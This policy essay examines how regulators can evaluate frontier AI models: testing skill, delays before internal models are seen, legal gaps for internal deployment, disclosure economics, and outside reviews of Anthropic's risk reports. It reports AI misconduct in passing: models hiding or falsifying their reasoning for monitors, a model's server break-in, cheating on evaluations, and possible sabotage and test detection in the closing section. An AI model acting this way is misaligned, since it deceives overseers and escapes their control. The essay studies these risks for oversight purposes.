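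Starace's own study is good evidence for this. He is an independent researcher who completed 5,907 test runs on five leading models using Inspect, the institute's free testing software, which came with a ready-made version of the benchmark and a working scaffold. None of the laser builders got that far from written sources. But he had to modify Inspect so that Google's model could use the same combination of tools as the others, and 348 planned runs never finished, mostly because of the software fault. Although the shared code saved him most of the work, he still needed enough skill to notice its errors and deal with them.

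AI assistants could reduce the need for skill further. They can write test code, try many scaffolds and read transcripts, as Claude did when Anthropic searched its logs. The weapons designers still needed judgment when they had programs to help them, but those programs could only calculate, while an AI assistant can also suggest what to try next. A regulator with good assistants could probably manage with fewer expert testers, but it would then depend on the company that made the assistants.

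The main objection is that new models keep making old know-how obsolete. *More compute, more capability* reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, so testers can't assume that what worked on the last model will work on the next. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI research, cites work by METR in which, on some tasks, differences in elicitation mattered much more than the model version. Shared knowledge also takes time to arrive. Models that could use much larger budgets appeared in November 2025, and AISI, which is unusually well equipped for an outside tester, published its first results on them in March 2026. A regulator deciding on a release in January could not have read those results. Shared code is therefore likely to help regulators a great deal with year-old models, but much less with the newest ones, which are usually the ones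 they have to decide about.

### How long know-how takes to move

A regulator can get know-how fastest by hiring someone a company has already spent years training. But that person's know-how starts to go out of date once they stop working with unreleased models, and hiring from industry can also lead to capture. Training newcomers avoids that risk but takes longer. The five to ten years estimated for weapons designers is probably too long for AI testing, because people can practise cheaply and often, and hardly anyone has ten years' experience with frontier models.

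Secondment means lending staff for a fixed period. A company engineer seconded to a regulator brings current knowledge but takes most of it away on leaving, unless officials have learned by working alongside the engineer. Officials seconded to a company bring knowledge back, but the regulator has to do without them for months. In Collins's study, four of the twelve links through which know-how reached a laboratory involved someone moving for a long period. The others relied on shorter contact such as visits and calls, which takes fewer resources but often had to be repeated.

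Regulators' staff can also work alongside a developer's testers on a particular model, much as outside evaluators have worked inside Anthropic. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models. METR's staff already had the skills, so a beginner would probably need longer. A regulator would also have to repeat some of this work for each major new model. If it had only two weeks to object to a release, the tuning alone could take all of that time.

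The people doing the teaching also lose time. One of the TEA laser's inventors told Collins that requests for talks and conference appearances had halted his development work for a year. The British laboratory that helped most of the others became harder to reach as enquiries increased. Frontier developers could face the same problem if several public bodies each wanted to learn from their staff. Regulators could reduce the burden by teaching one another, which the competing university laboratories mostly failed to do. In May 2026, for example, AISI announced an agreement with its Australian counterpart to work together on evaluation methods and share research findings.

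## How far do regulators lag behind unreleased and internally used models?

Even regulators with skilled testers need access to a model before they can test it. In 2025 and 2026, outsiders sometimes waited months for a measurement or a report, and some models may never be available outside the company that trained them.

### From a finished training run to the first report

Training has no clear end, because developers keep adjusting a model after the main run, and staff can start using a version as soon as it is useful. Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper collect statements about such internal use in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI wrote about 90% of the company's code and described Claude as playing a "very active role in designing the next Claude". Anthropic has since introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to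 improve future ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026).

Outside testers get access next, if the developer invites them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, one of its evaluations involves about 1,000 test runs followed by checks for cheating, which together take at least one to two weeks. Anthropic's 14 days would barely be enough for one evaluation. METR published its figure for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 19 November 2025, the day OpenAI released the model, and must therefore have had access beforehand. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in the same week, but METR did not publish its figure for that model until 3 February 2026, eleven weeks later. METR publishes these figures only for public models, so a regulator who follows them learns nothing about an unreleased model, even one that METR has already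 tested.

Written reports can take longer. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered its models as of 15 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on 5 November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If they had, the public got this outside opinion at least 113 days after the crossing. California's authorities may learn of a model sooner, through the confidential summaries of internal risk that large developers file every three months.

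A model's score can also be published months before its developer learns of an incident involving the model. METR published its score for Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February 2026, but Anthropic did not discover the January break-in by an early version of that model until August.

### Three gaps in the rules for internal use

Kwon and Casper found that the EU AI Act and its code of practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal bill from September 2025 all leave gaps for models that developers use only internally.

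The California and New York laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. Both separately require developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company. One gap is that neither law defines "extensively", which could refer to the number of staff, the hours of use or how much the company relies on the results. An official who thinks the duty has begun would therefore have trouble proving it.

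The EU's AI Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but it refers to general-purpose models only when a company places them on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act would still cover most models in internal use. They rely on a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, which treats a model as on the market once its provider has built it into a system and put that system into service. This reading is reasonable, but a developer could contest it because a recital cannot create a duty by itself.

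Another gap arises because models change between assessments. Customers want a stable product, which gives developers a reason to release distinct versions, but staff inside the company can retrain a model every week, connect it to new tools or split it into several variants. If a company makes 20 changes between two quarterly reports and each improves the model by 3%, no single change looks important, but together they improve it by about 80%. The EU code improves on a fixed schedule by calling for a new assessment after events such as giving the model more tools. But the developer still judges whether a change is "material", and the American laws likewise let the developer set the criteria for further disclosure.

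The last gap is missing information. Once a model is on sale, users complain about it, researchers study it, journalists write about it and competitors analyze it, whether or not the developer wants them to. Kwon and Casper argue that internal use produces none of this information.

Missing information also creates a circular problem, in which an authority cannot demand the facts that would show it has the power to demand them. Under the federal bill, for example, officials could demand code, training data and weights, but they would have to know whom to ask. A company could break its duty to take part for years without officials noticing, unless an employee spoke up or the company released the model.

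Regulators can't request information from a developer they don't know about, but this is less of an obstacle with the best-known companies. California officials don't need a register to know about OpenAI, and SB 53 requires large developers to submit their summaries without being asked. New York goes further by requiring large developers to register. But a register of companies does not list their models, and a summary does not include the test data behind it.

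### How much does a late look matter?

If model capability doubles every d days, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t days. A regulator whose newest information is t days old therefore underestimates current models by that factor. With a doubling time of 105 days and a delay of 182 days, capability doubles about 1.73 times, so the regulator underestimates it by a factor of about 3.3.

The usual measure for this is METR's time horizon, which works like AISI's time horizon for hacking tasks but uses a 50% chance of success instead of 80%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts METR's fitted doubling time since 2023 at about 129 days as of October 2026, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days. That makes 129 days a better central estimate than 105, which is near the fast end of the range.

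| Age of the regulator's information | Underestimate if capability doubles every 129 days | Underestimate if it doubles every 105 days |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's new waiting period) | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |
| 91 days (a quarterly report) | 1.6 times | 1.8 times |
| 113 days (METR's review of the July models) | 1.8 times | 2.1 times |
| 182 days (half a year) | 2.7 times | 3.3 times |

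In METR's data, Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of about 12 hours. If a regulator took that for the frontier but was six months behind, the frontier models would actually have time horizons of about 32 hours on the slower trend, or 40 hours on the faster one.

The ratios between models' time horizons are more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that affects all models equally cancels out when one divides today's horizon by last spring's. With a 10% change in the doubling time, a half-year lag would lead to an underestimate by a factor of between about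 2.4 and 3.0. Cheating by models is a bigger concern, because it inflates scores on the longest tasks, where the newest models gain most. Metavert reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

The tasks behind a time horizon come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so an official worried about biological weapons would learn little from it. The tasks are also self-contained, with answers that a computer can check. METR compares the human standard to a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project. A 12-hour horizon does not mean that a model can work unattended for 12 hours or do everything a person does in that time.

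The measure is especially weak on judgement. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included some tasks that require it. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

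A task that takes a person 2.7 times as long isn't necessarily 2.7 times as hard for a model, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that the tenfold step from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than the tenfold step from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours, which would include both the 32-hour and 40-hour figures in the example, were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The November update added longer tasks.

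The calculation assumes that unreleased models follow the trend of released ones. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that progress at Anthropic has become about twice as fast. Halving the doubling time would square the half-year growth factor, raising it from 2.7 to about 7.

An official who knows the delay and the trend can estimate what current models can do. If a report is six months old, for example, the official can assume that today's models have about three times the horizon it gives. But no one could have used this method to predict that a model was about to find a flaw in the internet's encryption.

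### What outsiders know about models held back

The fullest public account of unreleased models is a news story, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which Axios published on 24 November and which drew on more than two dozen sources. The sources said that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones that had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the models could be released safely. Some of the most advanced models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it for the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal, and whether to train new ones at all.

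This is good evidence of what many employees think, but weaker evidence about the models, since the sources are anonymous and the article contains no test results that a regulator could examine. Still, it is easy to believe that the companies have much stronger unreleased models. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

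Even basic facts about an unreleased model can get muddled on the way to a government. On 30 November, Amodei announced a delay to Anthropic's next model. According to the announcement, as quoted in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), the company had put off "pre-training", the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) also called it a training delay. But CNN's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

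The same day, a British MP asked the Foreign Secretary about Anthropic's decision "to pause the release of its next frontier AI model". The minister did not correct him in the reply of 3 December, published in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026). The wording matters to a regulator because a paused release means that a finished model exists, which staff may be using and testers could ask to see. If the company has put off pre-training, there is nothing to test yet. Anthropic will judge for itself whether it has made enough progress on safety and security. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei said the company might extend the delay if it was not satisfied with that progress by January.

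### The weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had already told the US government. The weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

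The public had spent that week trying to work out what was going on. On Monday Anthropic had published a different result, a theoretical attack on the newer standards that independent cryptographers considered impractical. On Wednesday three US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography already in use (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The agencies gave no details, so it was unclear whether they meant Monday's result. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes cybersecurity experts struggling to judge the threat while cryptocurrency prices plunged.

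Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed a new encryption threat separate from Anthropic's research, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. He said "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". His agency had heard about it from its American partner through classified channels.

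So both governments learned of the weaknesses, directly or indirectly, from the companies. But they did not have to take the companies' word that the weaknesses were real, because a cryptographer who has the argument can check it without using the model that found it. If American or British experts did so before their agencies gave advice, the agencies depended on the companies only to learn of the finding. Whitehouse's public remarks don't make clear whether British staff checked the mathematics themselves or accepted an American check, which would add a link to Hardwig's chain of trust.

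Few claims about a model are this easy to check, because the US National Security Agency is expert in cryptography and the companies had something definite to hand over. A company that says its model is under control has no equivalent of a proof, and testing the claim means experimenting on the model. Even in this case, the public has to take the companies' word for some things, such as their statement that they reported the weaknesses "promptly", which can't be checked without the dates. The companies are also moving their own systems to the newer standards by the first half of 2027, while the British agency has kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems. Perhaps two companies can move faster than a country, but without the details an outsider can't tell whether they also have a reason to hurry.

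### Is a model safer inside the company?

The cryptography case is also the best argument for holding models back. If the companies had released these models without looking for such weaknesses, a criminal or a hostile state might have used one to find the weaknesses first. Keeping the models internal gave defenders time. A company also knows the employees who use an internal model and can cut off their access at any moment.

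But Kwon and Casper point out that companies often give internal models fewer safeguards and more power. Staff may use versions that comply with any request. An internal system may be able to change the company's code or start training runs, which no public chatbot can do. Thieves may also target a secret model because it is valuable. OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face. An Anthropic spokesperson also told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

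Internal use gives off some outside signals, so Kwon and Casper slightly overstate the case when they write that it gives off none. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its servers, employees talked to Axios, and the companies announced a proof and a set of weaknesses. But these signals all came from an accident, a leak or the company's own choice, and none of them shows what a model does in an ordinary week. Outside evaluators might be able to see that if companies took them in and gave them "employee-like access", as Amodei (2026) proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

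Holding a model back therefore probably lowers the risk that outsiders will misuse it. But it does much less to reduce the risk that the model itself will misbehave, and it keeps the model from customers and outside researchers who might have noticed problems. So regulators have no reason to examine internal models less closely than released ones.

Much of regulators' scrutiny currently depends on a model's release. The British minister answered that the AI Security Institute tests the most capable models "prior to their deployment", but that timing doesn't apply to a model its developer never intends to deploy. If companies start keeping their best models for themselves, testing before release will cover a shrinking share of frontier models.

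Kwon and Casper suggest two other ways to decide when duties begin. The first depends on what a system does, such as whether the company relies on it for important work or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure. This fits the risk well, but the regulator would need the company to disclose what the system does. The second is a threshold for the total computing power a model has used while running, which is easier to verify but would catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. A regulator could combine them, using the computing threshold to decide when a company must disclose that a model exists, and what the model does to decide how closely to examine it. Officials could then ask about a model without first having to prove what it does.

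## When can a regulator trust evidence chosen by the company it regulates?

Even when officials can ask about a model, the developer often chooses which evidence they see. It can mislead them without lying, by reporting only the tests that went well. Since the early 1980s, economists have used mathematical models to work out when a reader can avoid being misled this way. Their best-known result is that, under certain conditions, a company gains nothing by withholding evidence because readers infer that the missing evidence is unfavorable.

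### Why silence can give a company away

Suppose every AI model has a safety score between 0 (dangerous) and 1 (safe), and all scores are equally common. A regulator who knows nothing about a model will estimate its score at 0.5. The developer knows the score and wants the regulator's estimate to be as high as possible. It can prove the score or stay silent, but it cannot fake the score.

If every developer stayed silent, the regulator would estimate each one's score at 0.5, so any developer with a higher score would benefit from disclosing it. Once those developers disclose, the remaining scores are all below 0.5, and the regulator's estimate for the silent developers drops to 0.25. Now every developer above 0.25 wants to disclose, which lowers the estimate to 0.125, and so on. In the end every developer discloses except one with a score of 0, for which disclosure makes no difference.

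In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Paul Milgrom describes a buyer who assumes that a salesman withholds information only if it is very unfavourable. The salesman's best response is to disclose everything. Economists call this unravelling, and *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) credits it to Milgrom's paper and another from the same year by Sanford Grossman. Milgrom writes mostly about the salesman and buyer, but he names a regulated firm and its regulator as another case.

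The disclosure doesn't depend on a law compelling it or on the company being public-spirited. But Milgrom points out that he assumes the buyer can check a great deal, including the statement "I have reported everything I know." A developer can prove that it ran a test and got a certain score, but it would struggle to prove that it ran no other tests.

### When the company may have nothing to show

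Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied companies that may have no evidence and cannot prove that they have none. Let p be the probability that a developer has a test result. It discloses the result if the score is above some threshold x and otherwise stays silent, so the regulator hears nothing from two groups:

- developers with no result, who make up a share 1 − p of the total and have an average score of 1/2
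- developers hiding a result, who make up a share px and have an average score of x/2

The regulator's estimate for a silent developer is the average over both groups:

[(1 − p)/2 + px²/2] / [(1 − p) + px]

A developer with a score of exactly x does equally well by disclosing or staying silent, so this estimate must equal x. Rearranging gives

(p/2)x² + (1 − p)x − (1 − p)/2 = 0

and the solution is x = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)).

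| Chance that a developer has a result (p) | Threshold for disclosing (x) | Share of all developers hiding a result | Chance that a silent developer is hiding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 21% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 22% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 9% | 90% |

If half of developers have results, a developer with proof that its model scores only 0.05 can stay silent, and the regulator will estimate the score at 0.41. This estimate is correct on average across silent developers, but it is too high for those hiding poor results and, on average, too low for those with no results. It therefore helps little when an official has to decide about one model.

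More testing can increase hiding. When p rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the share of developers hiding a result goes up because more of them have something to hide. Hiding becomes rare only when nearly every developer has a result and the regulator knows it.

### Why requiring tests does more than requiring results

A law requiring developers to disclose any results they have is hard to enforce if nobody else can tell whether a result exists, because a developer with a bad result can claim to have none at little risk. An honest developer can avoid having to disclose bad results by not testing. Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, find that firms learn more about their products' risks when disclosure is voluntary, because they can keep bad news to themselves. Dahm, González and Porteiro (2018), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*,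 find that stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting but also makes firms look for less information.

Developers may also avoid recording evidence of danger. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that without documentation requirements, companies in safety-critical fields have a perverse incentive to suppress such records. It notes that lawyers commonly advise them not to put this kind of information in writing.

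If a company registered its tests before starting them, the regulator would know which results exist. But *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2022) shows that registration can lead the company to stop testing when its safety standards are very different from the regulator's. The regulator then knows less than it would have if the company had tested in secret.

Suppose that 80 of 100 models are safe and 20 are dangerous, but nobody knows which. The regulator withdraws any model that is less than 70% likely to be safe, while the developers would withdraw a model only if it were less than 30% likely to be safe. A free test would prove 56 of the safe models safe and 8 of the dangerous ones dangerous. It would be inconclusive for the other 36, of which 24 are safe and 12 dangerous. Each of those 36 would be 67% likely to be safe, so the regulator would withdraw them,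 but the developers would want to keep them.

| Rule | What developers do | Dangerous models left on sale | Safe models withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing is optional, but developers must register it and report the results | Run no tests | 20 | 0 |
| Testing is optional and private | Test, and withdraw only models proven dangerous | 12 | 0 |
| Testing is compulsory, and developers must register it and report the results | Test and report everything | 0 | 24 |

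Registration without a duty to test gives the regulator the worst result, and compulsory testing gives the best by a small margin. A regulator with a 70% standard considers leaving one dangerous model on sale about as bad as withdrawing 2.3 safe ones, so it slightly prefers withdrawing 24 safe models to leaving 12 dangerous ones on sale.

A duty to run and register tests therefore does more than a duty to disclose tests already run, because it raises p to 1 and lets the regulator know that p is 1. In the simple model, developers would then disclose their scores even if the law let them keep the scores private, because the regulator would know that a silent developer was withholding scores.

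### Claims that nobody can check

Developers tell regulators some things without giving evidence that can be checked, such as that they are confident in their monitoring. Economists call this cheap talk. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that cheap talk can still convey some information, but only coarse information, as if the company could say which range the truth falls in but not where in that range.

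How coarse the company's reports are depends on its bias. Suppose the developer wants the regulator's estimate to exceed the true score by a fixed amount b, and dislikes errors above and below that target equally. If b were 0.1 and the regulator took exact numbers at face value, every developer would add 0.1 to its true score. The regulator would learn to subtract 0.1, developers would add more, and the numbers would soon be meaningless.

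Two messages are still credible, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". The regulator estimates the score as the midpoint of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. A developer with a score of 0.25 would like an estimate of 0.35, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it truthfully picks the lower message. A developer with a score of exactly 0.3 would like an estimate of 0.4, which is equally far from both.

N messages can remain credible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. That allows seven messages when b is 0.01, two when it is 0.1, and only one when it is 0.25 or more, in which case the regulator learns nothing. Even two messages, with the split at 0.3, reduce the regulator's average squared error by 63%. The lower range is narrower, so the regulator learns more from an admission of a problem than from a reassurance.

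All this depends on the developer wanting to exaggerate only a little. A lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of a firm that asks job applicants how good they are, and everyone answers that they are good. A developer that always wants the highest possible rating is in the same position, so its reassurances are worthless. One that expects to suffer badly from an accident has more reason to be candid. Frontier developers probably fall between the two, and may become more like the job applicants as an important release approaches.

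### Rivals read the warnings too

Developers can also lose something by disclosing a result. In the simple model, suppose every developer has a result but loses the equivalent of 0.1 on the safety scale by disclosing it. A developer with score x gets x − 0.1 by disclosing and x/2 by staying silent, so everyone below 0.2 stays silent. If 10% of developers have no result, the threshold rises to 0.35, compared with 0.24 when disclosure causes no loss. This follows from an equation in *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026).

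Bertomeu and colleagues also show that costs don't always prevent full disclosure. If disclosing cost 40% of the score, for instance, a developer at the top of the silent group would keep 60% of its score by disclosing and get 50% by staying silent, so unravelling would continue all the way down. They looked at companies' earnings forecasts too, which contain far more bad news than the older models allow. They attribute this to disclosure costs that vary between companies and that outsiders can't observe.

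Disclosing a risk can hurt a frontier developer, partly because its rivals learn from the disclosure. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) gives the example of Anthropic's April 2026 announcement that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The announcement warned defenders but also showed competitors what Anthropic could build. OpenAI expanded its own cybersecurity access programme shortly afterwards, although Ding notes that public records can't show whether the announcement affected OpenAI's release schedule.

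In Ding's model, a lab that has proof of a hazard decides whether to warn the public. A warning lets defenders prepare, but a rival may take it as a sign that the lab is ahead and speed up its own research. Advanced labs lose the most when rivals speed up, so they stay silent more often.

| Ding's worked example | Advanced labs that report a proven hazard | Other labs that do | Public warnings after which the rival speeds up | Change in accident risk, in percentage points |
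|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public warnings, smaller reward for reporting | 18% | 28% | 61% | −0.02 |
| Public warnings, larger reward | 33% | 50% | 100% | +0.08 |
| Smaller reward, with a confidential channel added | 31% | 33% | 8% | −0.16 |

The larger reward leads to more warnings but makes accidents more likely than if labs could not warn anyone. A confidential channel works much better because advanced labs can tell defenders without alerting the rival. The inputs are invented, so the directions of these effects matter more than their sizes. Anthropic and OpenAI did something similar when they told the US government about the weaknesses in cryptography before telling the public.

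There is some evidence from the medical device industry that safety information about rivals can slow innovation rather than speed it up. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration released 6 million previously withheld reports of device problems. *Negative Product Disclosure and Innovation* (Kao and Cunningham, 2026) found that innovation in the affected markets fell by 17%, mainly because firms reacted to information about competitors' products. Unlike a report that a device injured patients, a report that an AI model can find software flaws reveals a strength as well as a weakness. The kind of report a developer has to file probably determines whether its rivals slow down or speed up.

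*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a way to limit these drawbacks. Researchers could register that they hold restricted evidence, explain why it is restricted, and release it once the risk has fallen. A regulator would at least know that the evidence exists, which Dye's regulator does not. But the register itself might need to be confidential, because an entry for a code-breaking test would interest a rival.

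### More evidence than a regulator can read

A developer could also disclose more than officials can read. Milgrom finds that when a buyer can take in only some of the available facts, there is an equilibrium in which the salesman presents the most favourable ones. Suppose a model's scores on 20 safety tests are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the regulator has time to study three. If the developer picks its best three, they will average about 0.9, although all 20 average about 0.5.

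Milgrom's buyer is not fooled, because he knows how many facts there are and assumes that the missing ones are no better than the worst he was shown. A regulator that doesn't know how many tests the developer ran can't make this correction. Three scores averaging 0.9 would be impressive if the developer had run only three tests, but ordinary if it had run 20. With a register of tests, officials could count them and pick three at random for close study.

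A regulator may also be able to verify a result without understanding it. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests, for example, the same model scored far higher with a larger token budget, and both scores were correct. A developer that reported only the lower score would pass any check of its honesty. An official who didn't know that the budget mattered could verify that score but would have to take the developer's word that the test was fair.

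### Writing rules for a better-informed company

A regulator can sometimes avoid having to interpret evidence by giving the company a choice that reveals what it knows. *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (Baron and Myerson, 1982) considers a regulator who sets a monopoly's price without knowing its costs. The firm would like to exaggerate its costs to justify a high price. The regulator therefore makes both the price and a subsidy depend on the costs the firm reports, so that the firm gains nothing by exaggerating. The firm still keeps some extra profit, which the regulator allows in exchange for honest reporting.

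AI regulators do not generally subsidise developers. In *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers*, Amador and Bagwell (2022) remove the payments from Baron and Myerson's problem and find conditions under which a simple price cap is the best policy. A similar rule for AI would be a fixed limit that applied regardless of what the company reported.

Fines could serve some of the same purpose as subsidies. Suppose a developer can either release its model now and pay $1 billion if the model causes a serious incident, or delay the release for outside testing, with the delay costing it $100 million. A developer that puts the chance of an incident at 1% expects to pay $10 million in fines, so it releases now. One that puts the chance at 20% expects to pay $200 million, so it accepts the delay. From this choice, the regulator learns whether the developer puts the chance above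 or below 10%, without seeing any test results. But this works only if the developer could pay the fine, and a catastrophe might cost more than the company is worth.

Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, work out when such a scheme can perfectly separate compliant AI products from non-compliant ones. In their version, a company pays a fee to enter the market and receives a licence that lets it charge more, up to a cap, if its product behaves well in tests. The regulator sets the terms so that companies with compliant products can expect to make a profit, while those with non-compliant products can't expect to recover the fee and so choose to stay out.

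They prove that such a scheme exists if and only if the set of non-compliant test results is closed and convex. A closed set includes its boundary, and convex here means that any random mixture of non-compliant products is also non-compliant.

Suppose a rule requires at least 60% accuracy for each of two groups of users. Product A gets 90% for one group and 50% for the other, and product B gets the reverse, so both break the rule. A company that answers each request with A or B at random, with equal probability, gets 70% for both groups and complies. But its expected income is the average of what A and B would earn, so if neither could recover the fee, the mixture can't either. The regulator therefore has to exclude a compliant product or admit a non-compliant one.

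Many safety checklists have this problem because failing any one item makes a product non-compliant. A rule requiring a model to pass separate tests for biological, cyber and control risks would typically have it too. Requiring a minimum average score avoids the problem, but good results in some areas could then offset a dangerous result in another. Singh and colleagues suggest that regulators could instead treat all mixtures of non-compliant products as non-compliant, which keeps out the non-compliant products but also some compliant ones.

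The theorem is useful for spotting rules that can't work as intended, but it covers only part of frontier AI. It assumes that test results reflect how a product behaves in use, which may be false for a model that can detect when it is being tested. The licence also doesn't constrain a model that the developer never sells.

### Which assumptions hold for frontier AI?

| Assumption | Does it hold? |
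|---|---|
| The regulator can check the evidence it receives | Often for released models, rarely for internal ones |
| The regulator knows what evidence exists | No, unless developers have to register their tests |
| Disclosure is free | No, because rivals and attackers can use some of it |
| The regulator understands the evidence | Partly, with elicitation the weakest point |
| The regulator penalises silence | Uncertain |
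| The developer wants its model to look as safe as possible | Usually |
| The developer knows how safe its model is | Often not |

Milgrom's buyer can easily penalise a seller's silence by buying less. An official who blocks a model because its developer said nothing may have to defend that decision in court, or to a minister, without any evidence that the model is dangerous. If developers expect the official to back down, they lose nothing by staying silent, so unravelling does not start.

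Developers can also have reasons to make their models look dangerous. According to Ding, OpenAI's chief executive called Anthropic's presentation of Mythos "fear-based marketing". Whether or not that was fair, evidence of a dangerous ability can impress customers and investors. Officials should therefore be somewhat sceptical of alarming claims as well as reassuring ones, especially unproven alarming claims.

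The assumption that a developer knows its own model is the hardest to repair. Hadfield and Koh compare training an AI agent to writing a contract, which can never cover every situation, and conclude that developers can't be sure what the agent is optimising. Incentives can lead a company to reveal what it believes, but that belief may be wrong. If a developer could either release its model immediately and risk a fine or delay the release, one that wrongly put the risk at 1% would release immediately, and the regulator would take this as a good sign. The threat of a large fine at least gives the developer a reason to test more thoroughly before it chooses.

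## How accurate have developers' own risk reports been?

Milgrom and Dye worked out when a company gains by withholding evidence. Checking whether a frontier developer has done so requires comparing its public reports with the evidence behind them. The best record of such checks comes from METR, because Anthropic has let it read private versions of the company's risk reports and publish reviews of them. In each of five reviews between October 2025 and November 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe was low or very low. But it criticised much of the reasoning, and it thought the August 2026 report understated how much Anthropic's research had sped up.

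METR's agreement doesn't prove that Anthropic was right, since METR relied heavily on Anthropic's evidence. The absence of a catastrophe doesn't prove much either. If the chance of a catastrophe had been 10% in each reporting period, there would still be a 59% chance of getting through five periods without one, compared with 95% if the chance had been 1%. In a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026) calls companies' claims about losing control of AI "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove cleanly. So the best way to judge a report's accuracy is to look at the smaller claims that support its conclusion.

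| METR's review | Anthropic's claim | What METR saw | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low but not negligible | Unredacted report, an internal review, test data, answers from staff | Agreed, with 3 significant and 9 minor issues |
| March 2026 | Risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 is very low but not negligible | Unredacted report and other internal material | Agreed, but found several supporting claims weak |
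| May 2026 | Risk from Opus 4.6 automating research is very low | Redacted passages, an internal review, monitoring results, survey questions | Agreed, but on other evidence |
| 20 October 2026 | Risk from misalignment in the July 2026 models is low | Private report only | Agreed as a best guess |
| 5 November 2026 | Catastrophic risk from automated research with the July 2026 models is low | Private report and extensive internal data | Agreed, but thought a warning threshold might have been crossed |

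### A wrong answer about training

The series began with a practice report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. In it, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) considered whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might act on aims Anthropic had not intended and so help to cause a later catastrophe. They covered nine ways this could happen, such as poisoning the training data of future models or sabotaging decisions inside a government. They argued that Opus 4 was unreliable on long tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex ones, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

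For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR spent about two months reading drafts and asking questions. It sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, including several about the model's written reasoning. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to leave them out and act on them anyway. Anyone monitoring its reasoning would then be falsely reassured.

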